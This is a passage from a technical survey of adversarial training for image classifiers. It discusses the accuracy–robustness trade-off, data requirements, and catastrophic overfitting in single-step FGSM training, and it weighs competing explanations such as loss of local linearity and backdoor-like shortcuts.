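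strong feature = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

each weak feature = ηy + random noise, where the noise is normal with variance 1

Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the class more than 99.8% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, since the strong feature alone gives only 95% accuracy.

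An l∞ attack can change every feature at once. With a budget of 2η = 0.06, it moves the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so their average points to the wrong class more than 99.8% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier for this task can be both highly accurate and robust. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

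robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

against an l∞ attack with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 95% it is 95%, which the strong feature alone achieves.

Clean accuracy falls because the attack makes some examples of one class look exactly like clean examples of the other. If the attack reverses the weak features of a class +1 example whose strong feature is correct, the result has the same distribution as a clean class −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, so any answer it gives is right for one and wrong for the other. The attacked examples are 19 times as common as the clean ones (95% of their class, against 5%), so each additional percentage point of clean error raises robust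 accuracy by at most 19 points.

More training data would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a linear classifier with unlimited data in this setting, ordinary training reaches more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training makes the classifier ignore the weak features, which lowers clean accuracy to 95% and raises robust accuracy to the same level.

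Linear classifiers on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the digit, while adversarial training gave those pixels no weight. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding pixels with weaker correlations raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Natural error and boundary error

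Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share of clean images that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change its answer.

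We can split the AutoAttack results for the two adversarially trained networks in the first table into natural error and boundary error. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The single-step network of Wong and colleagues had 16.7% and 40.1%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 94.4%. Adversarial training removes more than half of the boundary error and adds a smaller amount of natural error.

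Zhang and colleagues give their own example of a conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class switches every ε. A classifier that follows the classes exactly has no natural error, but every point is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores the input and always gives the same answer is more robust. Its natural error is 50%, but it has no boundary error, so its robust error is also 50%.

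They turned the split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

E[ φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) ]

In this two-class version, f(X) is the network's score for the clean image X, and the sign of the score gives the predicted class. Y is the true class, X′ is any image within the budget, and φ is a loss that is small when its input is large and positive. The first term rewards correct predictions on clean images. The second penalises the network when a perturbation moves its score away from the class it predicts for the clean image, and doesn't use the true class. A smaller λ gives robustness more weight relative to clean accuracy.

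In practice, putting more weight on robustness doesn't always lower clean accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained TRADES networks on CIFAR-10 with the robustness term weighted at 1, 3 and 6. As the weight increased, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 43.7% to 46.6% to 48.6%, while clean accuracy rose from 85.0% to 85.5% and then fell to 84.5%. The split between the two kinds of error holds for any classifier and any data. It shows where the errors are, but not whether reducing one kind must increase the other.

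### Whether real images force a conflict

In the alternating example, points of different classes lie closer together than the attack can move them. Yang and colleagues checked whether this is true of real images by measuring the l∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. The smallest such distance was 0.212 (about 54/255) within the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.220 between test and training images. An attack with the usual budget of 8/255 can bring two images closer by at most 16/255, which is too little to make any of these differently labeled images identical.

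The street-number dataset SVHN contains a duplicate image with conflicting labels and a very noisy example. After three of its 73,257 images were removed, its smallest distance was 0.094, still more than twice the budget of 0.031. The results for MNIST and a subset of ImageNet were similar, apart from a few duplicates and noisy images.

Yang and colleagues prove that if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands every perturbation smaller than r. They prove it by constructing one, which picks the class with the member nearest to the input. A clean example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from all others. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the right class remains the closest. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit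 on perturbation size.

They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification. They also reply to Tsipras and colleagues. In that paper's example, the two classes overlap because Gaussian noise is unbounded, and the theorem requires a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features.

The measured distances are not enough to support this conclusion. A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, because the l∞ distance is the largest difference in any feature, and among thousands of noisy features there is nearly always a large one. With 50,000 examples and 10,000 weak features, even the closest pair from opposite classes would normally differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the budget is only 0.06. So the distances show that no two images in the collection force a conflict, but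 they can't rule one out for new images from the same source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns whole distributions while their measurements concern finite datasets. To apply the theorem, they assume that the datasets are representative.

Distances between clean images also don't show whether a perturbed image still belongs to its class, because it can be far from every image of another class and still be unrecognisable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and found that some l∞ attacks produce images that no longer fit their original label. Full robustness at the standard budget is the wrong goal for these images.

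The more useful evidence from Yang and colleagues may be the difference between training and test accuracy. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of perturbed ones, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% of test images. The ordinary network's accuracy on clean images fell less, from 100% in training to 93.8% in testing. The PGD-trained network therefore had enough capacity to be accurate and robust on its training images, but its accuracy fell on new ones.

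Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation. It raised the clean accuracy of the PGD-trained network to 85.2% and left its robust accuracy about the same, at 43.1%. With TRADES at the highest weight, clean accuracy barely changed (84.7%), but robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. The gains were larger on SVHN. All the robust CIFAR-10 networks still had clean accuracy at least seven points lower than a network with ordinary training.

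### Too little data

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be much harder to learn than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for another artificial task in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. The task has two classes, with points scattered around θ for one class and −θ for the other. Each point has d features, each entry of θ has a magnitude of about 1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ of about d^(1/4).

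One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier here. Multiplying the example by its class gives w, a noisy estimate of θ. To classify a new point, the program multiplies each of its features by the matching entry of w and adds up the results. The useful part of this sum grows in proportion to d, while the noise mostly cancels.

An attacker can stop the noise in the entries of w from cancelling. As with FGSM, the worst l∞ change shifts the sum by ε‖w‖₁, and here it lowers the sum by roughly ε × d × σ = ε·d^(5/4), which exceeds the useful part for large d. Averaging n training examples divides the noise in w by √n, so the useful part is larger than the attack's effect once n exceeds about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues show that, up to a logarithmic factor, any learning algorithm needs on the order of ε²√d examples for robust accuracy, where one was enough for clean accuracy.

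In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a robust network fitted the perturbed training images almost perfectly but reached only 47% accuracy on perturbed test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. These results explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why robust training lowers accuracy on clean images.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled data to a training set can make a model worse, even when the true rule has no clean or robust error. Their example is a linear model with three weights. When several settings of the weights fit the data, training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

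Let the true weights be (1, 0, 1), and let the only training input be (0, 0, 1). Training learns the third weight correctly and leaves the others at zero, so the first weight is wrong by 1. Suppose we add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The first two weights must then sum to 1, and the solution with the smallest norm sets both to 0.5. The error in the first weight falls to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct before, is now also wrong by 0.5.

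Whether this helps depends on how much new inputs vary in each direction. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of the first two input coordinates, and the coordinates are uncorrelated, the test error changes from λ₁ to 0.25λ₁ + 0.25λ₂, so it rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With enough further data, all three weights would be right and the harm would disappear.

Adversarial training can also make a fitted curve less accurate. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses a true function shaped like a staircase. A few training points lie along a straight line that approximates the whole staircase well. Requiring the curve to be flat around each training point is correct locally, because every step is flat, but it makes the curve bend away from the true function between and beyond the points. With training points on every step, the robust fit is more accurate than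 the standard one.

If this is also what happens in image classification, extra images should recover some clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with robust self-training, which needs no extra human labels:

1. An ordinary network trains on the labelled images.
2. It assigns labels to 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection.
3. A new network trains on both sets, with an ordinary loss and an adversarial one.

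With PGD training, the extra images raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. The extra images seem to matter more than the combined loss. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of the method on the labelled images alone, clean accuracy was 83.9% to 85.1%, at most 1.6 points above that of their PGD-trained network.

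But extra images also help ordinary training, and the same 500,000 raised its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.4%. With the extra images, PGD training was 4.6 points less accurate than ordinary training, compared with 7.9 points without them.

### What each explanation predicts

If accurate classification depends on fragile features, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, some loss of clean accuracy should remain however much data the network is trained on. If the problem is a shortage of data, the loss should shrink towards zero as the training set grows. If the separation argument is right, training methods that generalise well from the available data can also remove the loss. The split into natural and boundary error is compatible with any of these outcomes.

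The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy varies with the size of the training set. Tsipras and colleagues found that it helped with few images and hurt with more, as the section on mixed batches described, while Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images. A theoretical study by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite, suggests how both can be right. For a weak enough attack, the gap in that study first grows with the amount of data and then falls to zero. For a strong attack it never closes, because the perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer.

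In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct an artificial task that combines a fragile feature with a shortage of data. The class depends on a list of strong features, each +1 or −1, through an arbitrary rule. One additional feature is tiny but always identifies the class. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. A robust one can't use it and has to learn the rule, which means seeing the combinations of strong features one by one. A perfect robust classifier exists, but with 22 strong features it can't be learned from 50,000 training examples. There are about 4.2 million combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess on the rest.

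They found something similar in CIFAR-10. They sorted the directions in which the images vary from the most variable to the least. An ordinary network trained on only the first 16 directions, which held 72% of the variance, reached about 43% test accuracy. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variance, yet a network trained on the remaining directions reached about 85%. The last 1,024 directions held 0.02% of the variance, and accuracy was still 39%. An attacker can easily erase variations this small.

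Doubling the training set added about five points of robust accuracy in their experiments. These used networks whose design guarantees a certain robustness, with an l2 budget of 36/255, so the gain may differ for adversarial training. The finding on small variations is good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains the fragile but useful information that Tsipras and colleagues assumed. It doesn't show that the sturdier information is insufficient, and people's ability to recognise most of these images despite small perturbations suggests that it is enough. Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features that people never use, and would lose that part under robust training even if a better classifier exists.

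A shortage of data is probably the larger cause in practice, since it is the one experiments have managed to reduce. It is still unknown whether enough data would remove the loss completely, and the amount needed may be impossible to obtain in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* fitted trends to 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 and predicted that the methods of 2024 would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

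Clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each CIFAR-10 image, clean accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Photographs vary in these ways, so learning to ignore such changes does not reduce clean accuracy and may improve it.

### The least confident images in single-step training

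The explanations so far treat all training images alike. Zhao and colleagues tested whether some images account for more of the drop in clean accuracy than others, using single-step training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They sorted each batch of 128 images by the network's confidence and divided it into 32 groups of four. They changed the perturbation budget of one group to 4/255 or 12/255 and left the others at 8/255.

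Halving the budget improved clean accuracy for every group tested. For the least confident group, it raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points, accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.47, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another multi-step method, by 0.41. Easing the attack on about 3% of the images therefore recovered roughly a tenth of the clean accuracy that single-step training loses. Each gain in robust accuracy amounts to fewer than 50 of the 10,000 test images, a difference that changing the random seed might also produce, so it is safer to conclude only that the smaller budget did not harm robustness.

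The network already misclassified most of the images in the least confident group. Zhang and colleagues count such images as natural error, and pushing them further from the correct class can't reduce the boundary error. They still affect training heavily because they produce the largest gradients. Larger perturbations of these images did more damage and could set off catastrophic overfitting. The network tolerated larger perturbations of confident images, which slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

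Changing the training labels had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues divided each batch into eight groups and, in the least confident group, lowered the target value of the most likely wrong class by 0.1. Clean accuracy rose by 1.18 points on average and accuracy under PGD by 1.40, while accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack changed little.

A theoretical result agrees with this. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a two-class task in which the useful signal in hard examples is smaller than the attack's budget, so an attack can reverse it. As the number of hard training examples grows, the adversarially trained classifier becomes less accurate on easy test examples, with or without an attack. On hard test examples, its clean accuracy improves but its robust accuracy falls.

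Zhao and colleagues used these findings in a full training method that adjusts the labels and varies the budget from 4/255 for the least confident images to 12/255 for the most confident. It reached 82.7% clean accuracy, compared with 81.7% without the variable budgets, but remained about ten points below ordinary training. TDAT, the earlier single-step method that did best under PGD-10 in their comparison, had 82.5% clean accuracy. Under PGD-10 the new method reached 60.4% and TDAT 56.4%, but under AutoAttack both reached 48.1%.

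## When robustness to the training attack hides a collapse

Single-step training can fail completely while its own training figures improve. The network keeps classifying FGSM examples correctly, but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. Both attacks have the same norm and the same budget, and they differ only in how they choose a change within that limit. (Transfer from one norm to another is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

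Wong and colleagues identified this failure in 2020 and named it catastrophic overfitting. Their plain FGSM network had 85.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. With a random starting point, PGD accuracy was 44.0%, and lengthening the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. A step of 16/255 reduced it to 0.0%. A step that long spans the whole permitted range, so clipping leaves every colour value at one of its two limits, wherever it started. The learning rate schedule and the number of epochs can also make a collapse more likely. Wong and colleagues suggested that catastrophic overfitting was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

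Ordinary overfitting is a gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. In catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero on the training images too, because the network has overfitted to the attack used in training. This collapse usually takes less than an epoch, whereas robust overfitting is a gradual loss of robustness on test images late in multi-step training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives an example of robust overfitting in which a PGD-trained network's robust accuracy peaked at 47.8% and drifted down to 42.5% by the end of training.

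### The collapse, batch by batch

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of the collapse. PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. To follow the change more closely, Pan repeated plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

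Within 100 batches, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack, FGSM, and a PGD attack on the same images fell from 0.82 to 0.00. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions agree, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Two random directions among 3,072 colour values also have a cosine close to 0, so by the end FGSM's direction matched PGD's no better than a random one would.

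Clean accuracy rises because the network is in effect training on clean images once FGSM stops producing harmful changes. It recovers some of the accuracy it lost to adversarial training. Anyone who monitors only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack will see both improve.

Pan also saved a checkpoint of one run every 25 batches, which showed that the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches. Pan attacked the same 1,000 held-out images at each checkpoint, from identical random starting points, and counted an image as failed once the attack had succeeded at three checkpoints in a row. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median one. The network had classified these images by a narrower margin (the correct class's score minus the next highest), with a median of 1.02 compared with 1.62 for the rest. Images failed in a partly similar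 order in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

A short warning comes before robustness falls. In smoothed curves from three runs, the cosine between the training attack and PGD declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. Smoothing stretches out a sudden change, so the real warning may be shorter. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, a related measure began to fall only about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Measurements taken once per epoch will usually miss the warning. Pan looked for two standard statistical warning signs in per-epoch records of 11 collapsed runs and found them in only three.

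### A path that hardly changes the training loss

It is puzzling that training does not return to a robust network, since it had produced one an epoch earlier. To investigate, Pan compared the current weights, w, with their running average, w̄. After each batch, the running average is updated to 99.95% of its previous value plus 0.05% of the current weights.

The averaged weights stayed robust throughout the collapse, with PGD-10 accuracy between 44% and 46%. This is partly because the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average, but the average often stays robust for much longer. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in four runs and never collapsed in the other seven. In nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs, it always collapsed, with a delay of 1 to 29 epochs. Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to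 this average when robustness drops.

With a robust set of weights and a collapsed one to compare, Pan tested the networks on the straight line between them:

w(α) = w̄ + α(w − w̄)

Setting α to 0 gives the average, 1 gives the current weights, and 0.5 gives the midpoint between them. At each value of α, Pan recomputed the attack and measured the training loss and the PGD-10 accuracy. The test used 12 pairs of weights, saved 100 batches apart, six from before the collapse and six from after.

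The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its initial level along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its initial value and began to fall steeply at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8. If the average starts at 45% accuracy, the current weights have 10% to 14%.

Gradient descent moves the weights according to the slope of the training loss. If η is the learning rate and v is the direction from the average to the current weights, an update moves the weights along v by

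−η(∇L·v)

on average. Where the loss is nearly flat along v, this product is close to zero, so training does almost nothing to reverse the move. No barrier of high loss separates the collapsed network from the robust one. The way back is open, but the training loss provides hardly any push along it.

The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. In a CIFAR-10 run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss a good deal. Pan trained with strong label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class well below 100% and so keeps the loss from reaching zero. At Pan's setting, the usual definition gives a minimum loss of about 1.4, while a network that divides its probability evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measured loss included the smoothing, a change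 of 7.5% could cover about a sixth of that range.

It is also unclear what starts the move. Pan describes the weights as drifting under the random noise of training, but also finds that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. The runs in this experiment used plain FGSM training, so something in the training is probably pushing the weights towards the collapse. The interpolation test is better at explaining why the network fails to recover than why it collapses.

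### Robust at one distance, fragile at another

A collapsed network can withstand FGSM at the budget used in training but fail against a weaker version of the same attack. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. When they trained a network with FGSM at 8/255, its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The table compares a collapsed network with one trained on PGD-10, both on CIFAR-10.

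| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM, % | FGSM-trained, under PGD, % | PGD-trained, under FGSM, % | PGD-trained, under PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| 5/255 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 63.1 |
| 9/255 | 58.1 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 45.9 |
| 13/255 | 49.3 | 0.1 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| 17/255 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 17.0 |

True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily under both attacks, but the collapsed network's FGSM accuracy more than doubles between 3/255 and 5/255. An attacker with a budget of 5/255 could use the 3/255 perturbations, so the collapsed network's true robust accuracy at 5/255 is at most 38.2%, even though its FGSM accuracy there is higher. Running FGSM at a smaller budget than the one used in training can therefore reveal a collapse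 without any multi-step attack.

The explanation lies in the shape of the loss. The FGSM direction defines a straight line leading away from each image, and plain FGSM training always takes a step of the same length along it. It never measures the loss at the points in between. Teymourian and colleagues describe three stages:

1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line as the perturbation grows, so the full step is close to the worst one.
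2. A few batches before the collapse, the network's decision boundary begins to curve around both the clean image and the FGSM example. The loss between them rises, but the network still classifies that region correctly.
3. The bend grows until the network misclassifies the region in between. A short step now lands inside it, and the full step lands beyond it.

The curved loss from the background section, 3δ − 40δ², peaks partway along the full step. A network trained only on the full step gets no signal that a step about a third as long would do harm.

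Teymourian and colleagues argue that when the full FGSM step makes images easier to classify, training on them distorts the loss further and makes the next FGSM examples even less useful. They plotted the loss around an image for CIFAR-10 and two sets of medical images. Networks with ordinary training had irregular loss surfaces with no common pattern. The collapsed networks all had a bump close to the image and a flatter region beyond it in the FGSM direction.

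When Teymourian and colleagues trained with larger budgets, FGSM accuracy peaked at larger test budgets. But in the table, accuracy is much higher at 5/255 than at 9/255, even though 9/255 is closer to the training budget. The network seems to have overfitted to a range of perturbation sizes that need not be centred on the one used in training.

Wong and colleagues had already seen signs of this in 2020. When they attacked a robust network with PGD, most colour values changed by close to the maximum allowed. On a collapsed network, more of them changed by an intermediate amount, which never happens in the examples that plain FGSM training uses.

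The damage extends beyond the bend along the FGSM line. At 3/255, the collapsed network classified 38.2% of images correctly under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD, so other perturbations within the same limit must cause errors on many of the images it classified correctly after the single step. This agrees with Pan's cosine of 0.00, which shows that PGD ends in a direction unrelated to the FGSM step.

### Gradient masking and the three-step attack

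Like many early defences, the collapsed network has gradient masking, meaning that its gradients no longer lead an attack to the harmful changes. Single-step training can produce this fault by itself, because the loss on FGSM examples falls whether the network becomes robust to the changes that FGSM finds or changes its gradients so that FGSM finds harmless ones.

Testing with a multi-step attack can also hide the collapse. Pan tested the collapsing network with PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255. Accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while the network was failing against PGD-10. Pan suggests that the scores become so saturated around the image that the loss is nearly flat there, and a short attack stalls before leaving that region.

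The number of attack steps may also matter. Three steps of 2/255 can move a colour value by at most 6/255 from its starting point. If all three go in the same direction, the attack can stop about 6/255 from the image, a distance at which the collapsed network of Teymourian and colleagues was unusually accurate. With more steps, the attack can change direction and reach other parts of the permitted region.

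Three steps are therefore not enough to rule out a collapse, but a reliable check can still take little computation. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. This was enough to detect the collapse in their experiments. Stopping the plain FGSM run early gave a network with 38.9% PGD accuracy but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

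Even a long PGD attack can understate the damage. Two runs of another single-step method that Pan tested ended with about 92% clean accuracy and about 25% accuracy under PGD-50, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. In one run, PGD-10 accuracy on the 1,000 held-out images stayed at 59% to the end of training, so the routine check during training did not reveal the problem. Pan attributes this to the network memorising the validation distribution, which is surprising because it did not train on those images.

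### Whether varied perturbations prevent the bend

Researchers agree that the loss becomes sharply curved at the collapse, but they disagree about the cause. Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples vary too little. Plain FGSM moves nearly every colour value by exactly ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the permitted region and may become robust only there. A random start adds examples from the interior.

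Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running the ten-step PGD attack as usual during training and then moving every colour value to the nearer of its two limits, so that the network trained only on corners. The resulting network had 50.6% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM training. Training only on corners is therefore harmless if the attack finds effective ones.

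Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbation. With the random-start version of FGSM that Wong and colleagues recommend, the perturbation after clipping has the same average Euclidean length as a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a 7/255 step and no random start, robust accuracy was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%. All three runs used early stopping.

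Teymourian and colleagues still consider variety important, citing N-FGSM, a method with strong random noise and no clipping to the budget, which often avoids the collapse even though its perturbations are not shorter. The corner experiment doesn't completely contradict them, since PGD's corners lie in more varied directions than FGSM's, but it shows that a fixed perturbation size is not enough to cause the collapse. A test of their own method, SORA, which adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss, supports this. On a set of medical images, removing the random variation in step size lowered PGD-10 accuracy by only 0.2 points, while removing the curvature adjustment lowered it by 28 points.

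### Loss of local linearity

The explanation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion prefer is that the network stops being locally linear, so FGSM no longer approximates the worst change. They measure linearity by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy:

gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

where η is random noise within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient has the same direction at both points. In their CIFAR-10 run it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, as PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Even random noise was by then enough to turn the gradient almost completely.

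Any collapse involves some loss of linearity, because FGSM finds the worst change exactly when the gradient is constant. The drop in gradient alignment could therefore be just another description of FGSM's failure. The order of events is more informative. In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, alignment began to fall at about batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy separated at about batch 3,825. Only after that did the share of FGSM examples that were easier than the originals rise. Such examples may make a collapse worse, but they probably don't start it.

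Andriushchenko and Flammarion found one cause of the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that the network slides across the image. At a budget of 10/255, this network collapsed in the same way as a deep one. One of its filters had come to resemble a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. Such a filter outputs almost nothing on smooth parts of a photograph, but it amplifies fine noise.

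In this network, the filter's output was mostly negative on clean images, and the next operation sets negative values to zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. Adding faint random noise made nearly half the outputs positive, so a different set of connections determined the gradient. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set this one filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This shows that a learned sensitivity to noise can destroy linearity. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

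The effect of the budget also supports the linearity account, because a linear approximation gets worse over longer distances. On CIFAR-10, FGSM training worked at budgets up to 6/255, and a random start extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy with a random start was 0%. Training with two PGD steps also collapsed, but only at larger budgets. ImageNet was an exception. At 6/255, training with a random start lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, even though a random start shortens the perturbations and should therefore help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this result may be due to chance.

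### Shortcuts that resemble a backdoor

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern to some of the training images and labels them with a chosen class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever it detects the pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, propose that FGSM perturbations come to act as such patterns. The perturbations can carry information about the true label, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found. In Zhao and Zhang's account, the network develops one route that uses the original image and another that uses the perturbation.

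Their main test penalises perturbation patterns common to a class. During training at 16/255, twice the usual budget, they kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and pushed new perturbations away from it. On CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the final accuracy of single-step training with a random start from 0.0% to 34.0% under PGD-10. It also prevented the collapse on CIFAR-100, in a second network design and in a second training method.

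The result is consistent with the backdoor account, but penalties based on other theories can also prevent a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion designed the GradAlign penalty to keep gradients aligned, and it prevented a collapse in their experiments at 16/255, although it failed in all three runs by Zhao and colleagues at that budget. Preventing a collapse is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

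Direct measurements of the perturbations give less support to the idea that each class has its own recognisable pattern. If it did, the perturbations within a class should look alike. Zhao and colleagues found that they were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. The perturbations of different classes were also easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped after it. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the class pattern is only a small component of the perturbation after the collapse.

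High accuracy on FGSM examples isn't clear evidence of a shortcut either. One collapsed CIFAR-100 network classified 39.4% of clean test images and 47.4% of FGSM examples correctly, which looks like label leaking. But it classified 52.4% correctly when the only change to the test images was the random noise from which the attack starts. That noise carries no information about the label, so the network may simply have adapted to noisy images.

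The two papers that examined the weights also disagree about where the change occurs. Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks contained weights far from their layer's average, and that penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse. They suggest that such weights form most of the shortcut. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the groups of weights with the largest changes (the top 20%) to their values from before the collapse. This raised PGD-10 accuracy only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. If that network has a shortcut, it also involves weights that changed less.

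### Forgetting features that classes share

Wei and colleagues connect the collapse to features shared by more than one class. Wheels, for example, help a network recognise both automobiles and trucks. A shared feature helps rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10 but also raises the score of a wrong class. Wei and colleagues argue that once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on such features, even though this makes it less robust on new images.

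A network's score for a class is a weighted sum of its internal features. For each class, Wei and colleagues list how much each feature contributes to the score and average this list over attacked test images of the class. They then compute the cosine similarity between the average lists for each pair of classes and add up the positive values. A high total means the network uses many of the same features for different classes.

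After a catastrophic collapse on CIFAR-10, the total was 2.1, lower than at the network's most robust point. But even without a collapse, the total fell from 25.6 to 9.0 in multi-step training at 8/255, while robust accuracy fell by only 5.3 points. Losing most of the shared features is therefore not enough to bring robust accuracy to zero.

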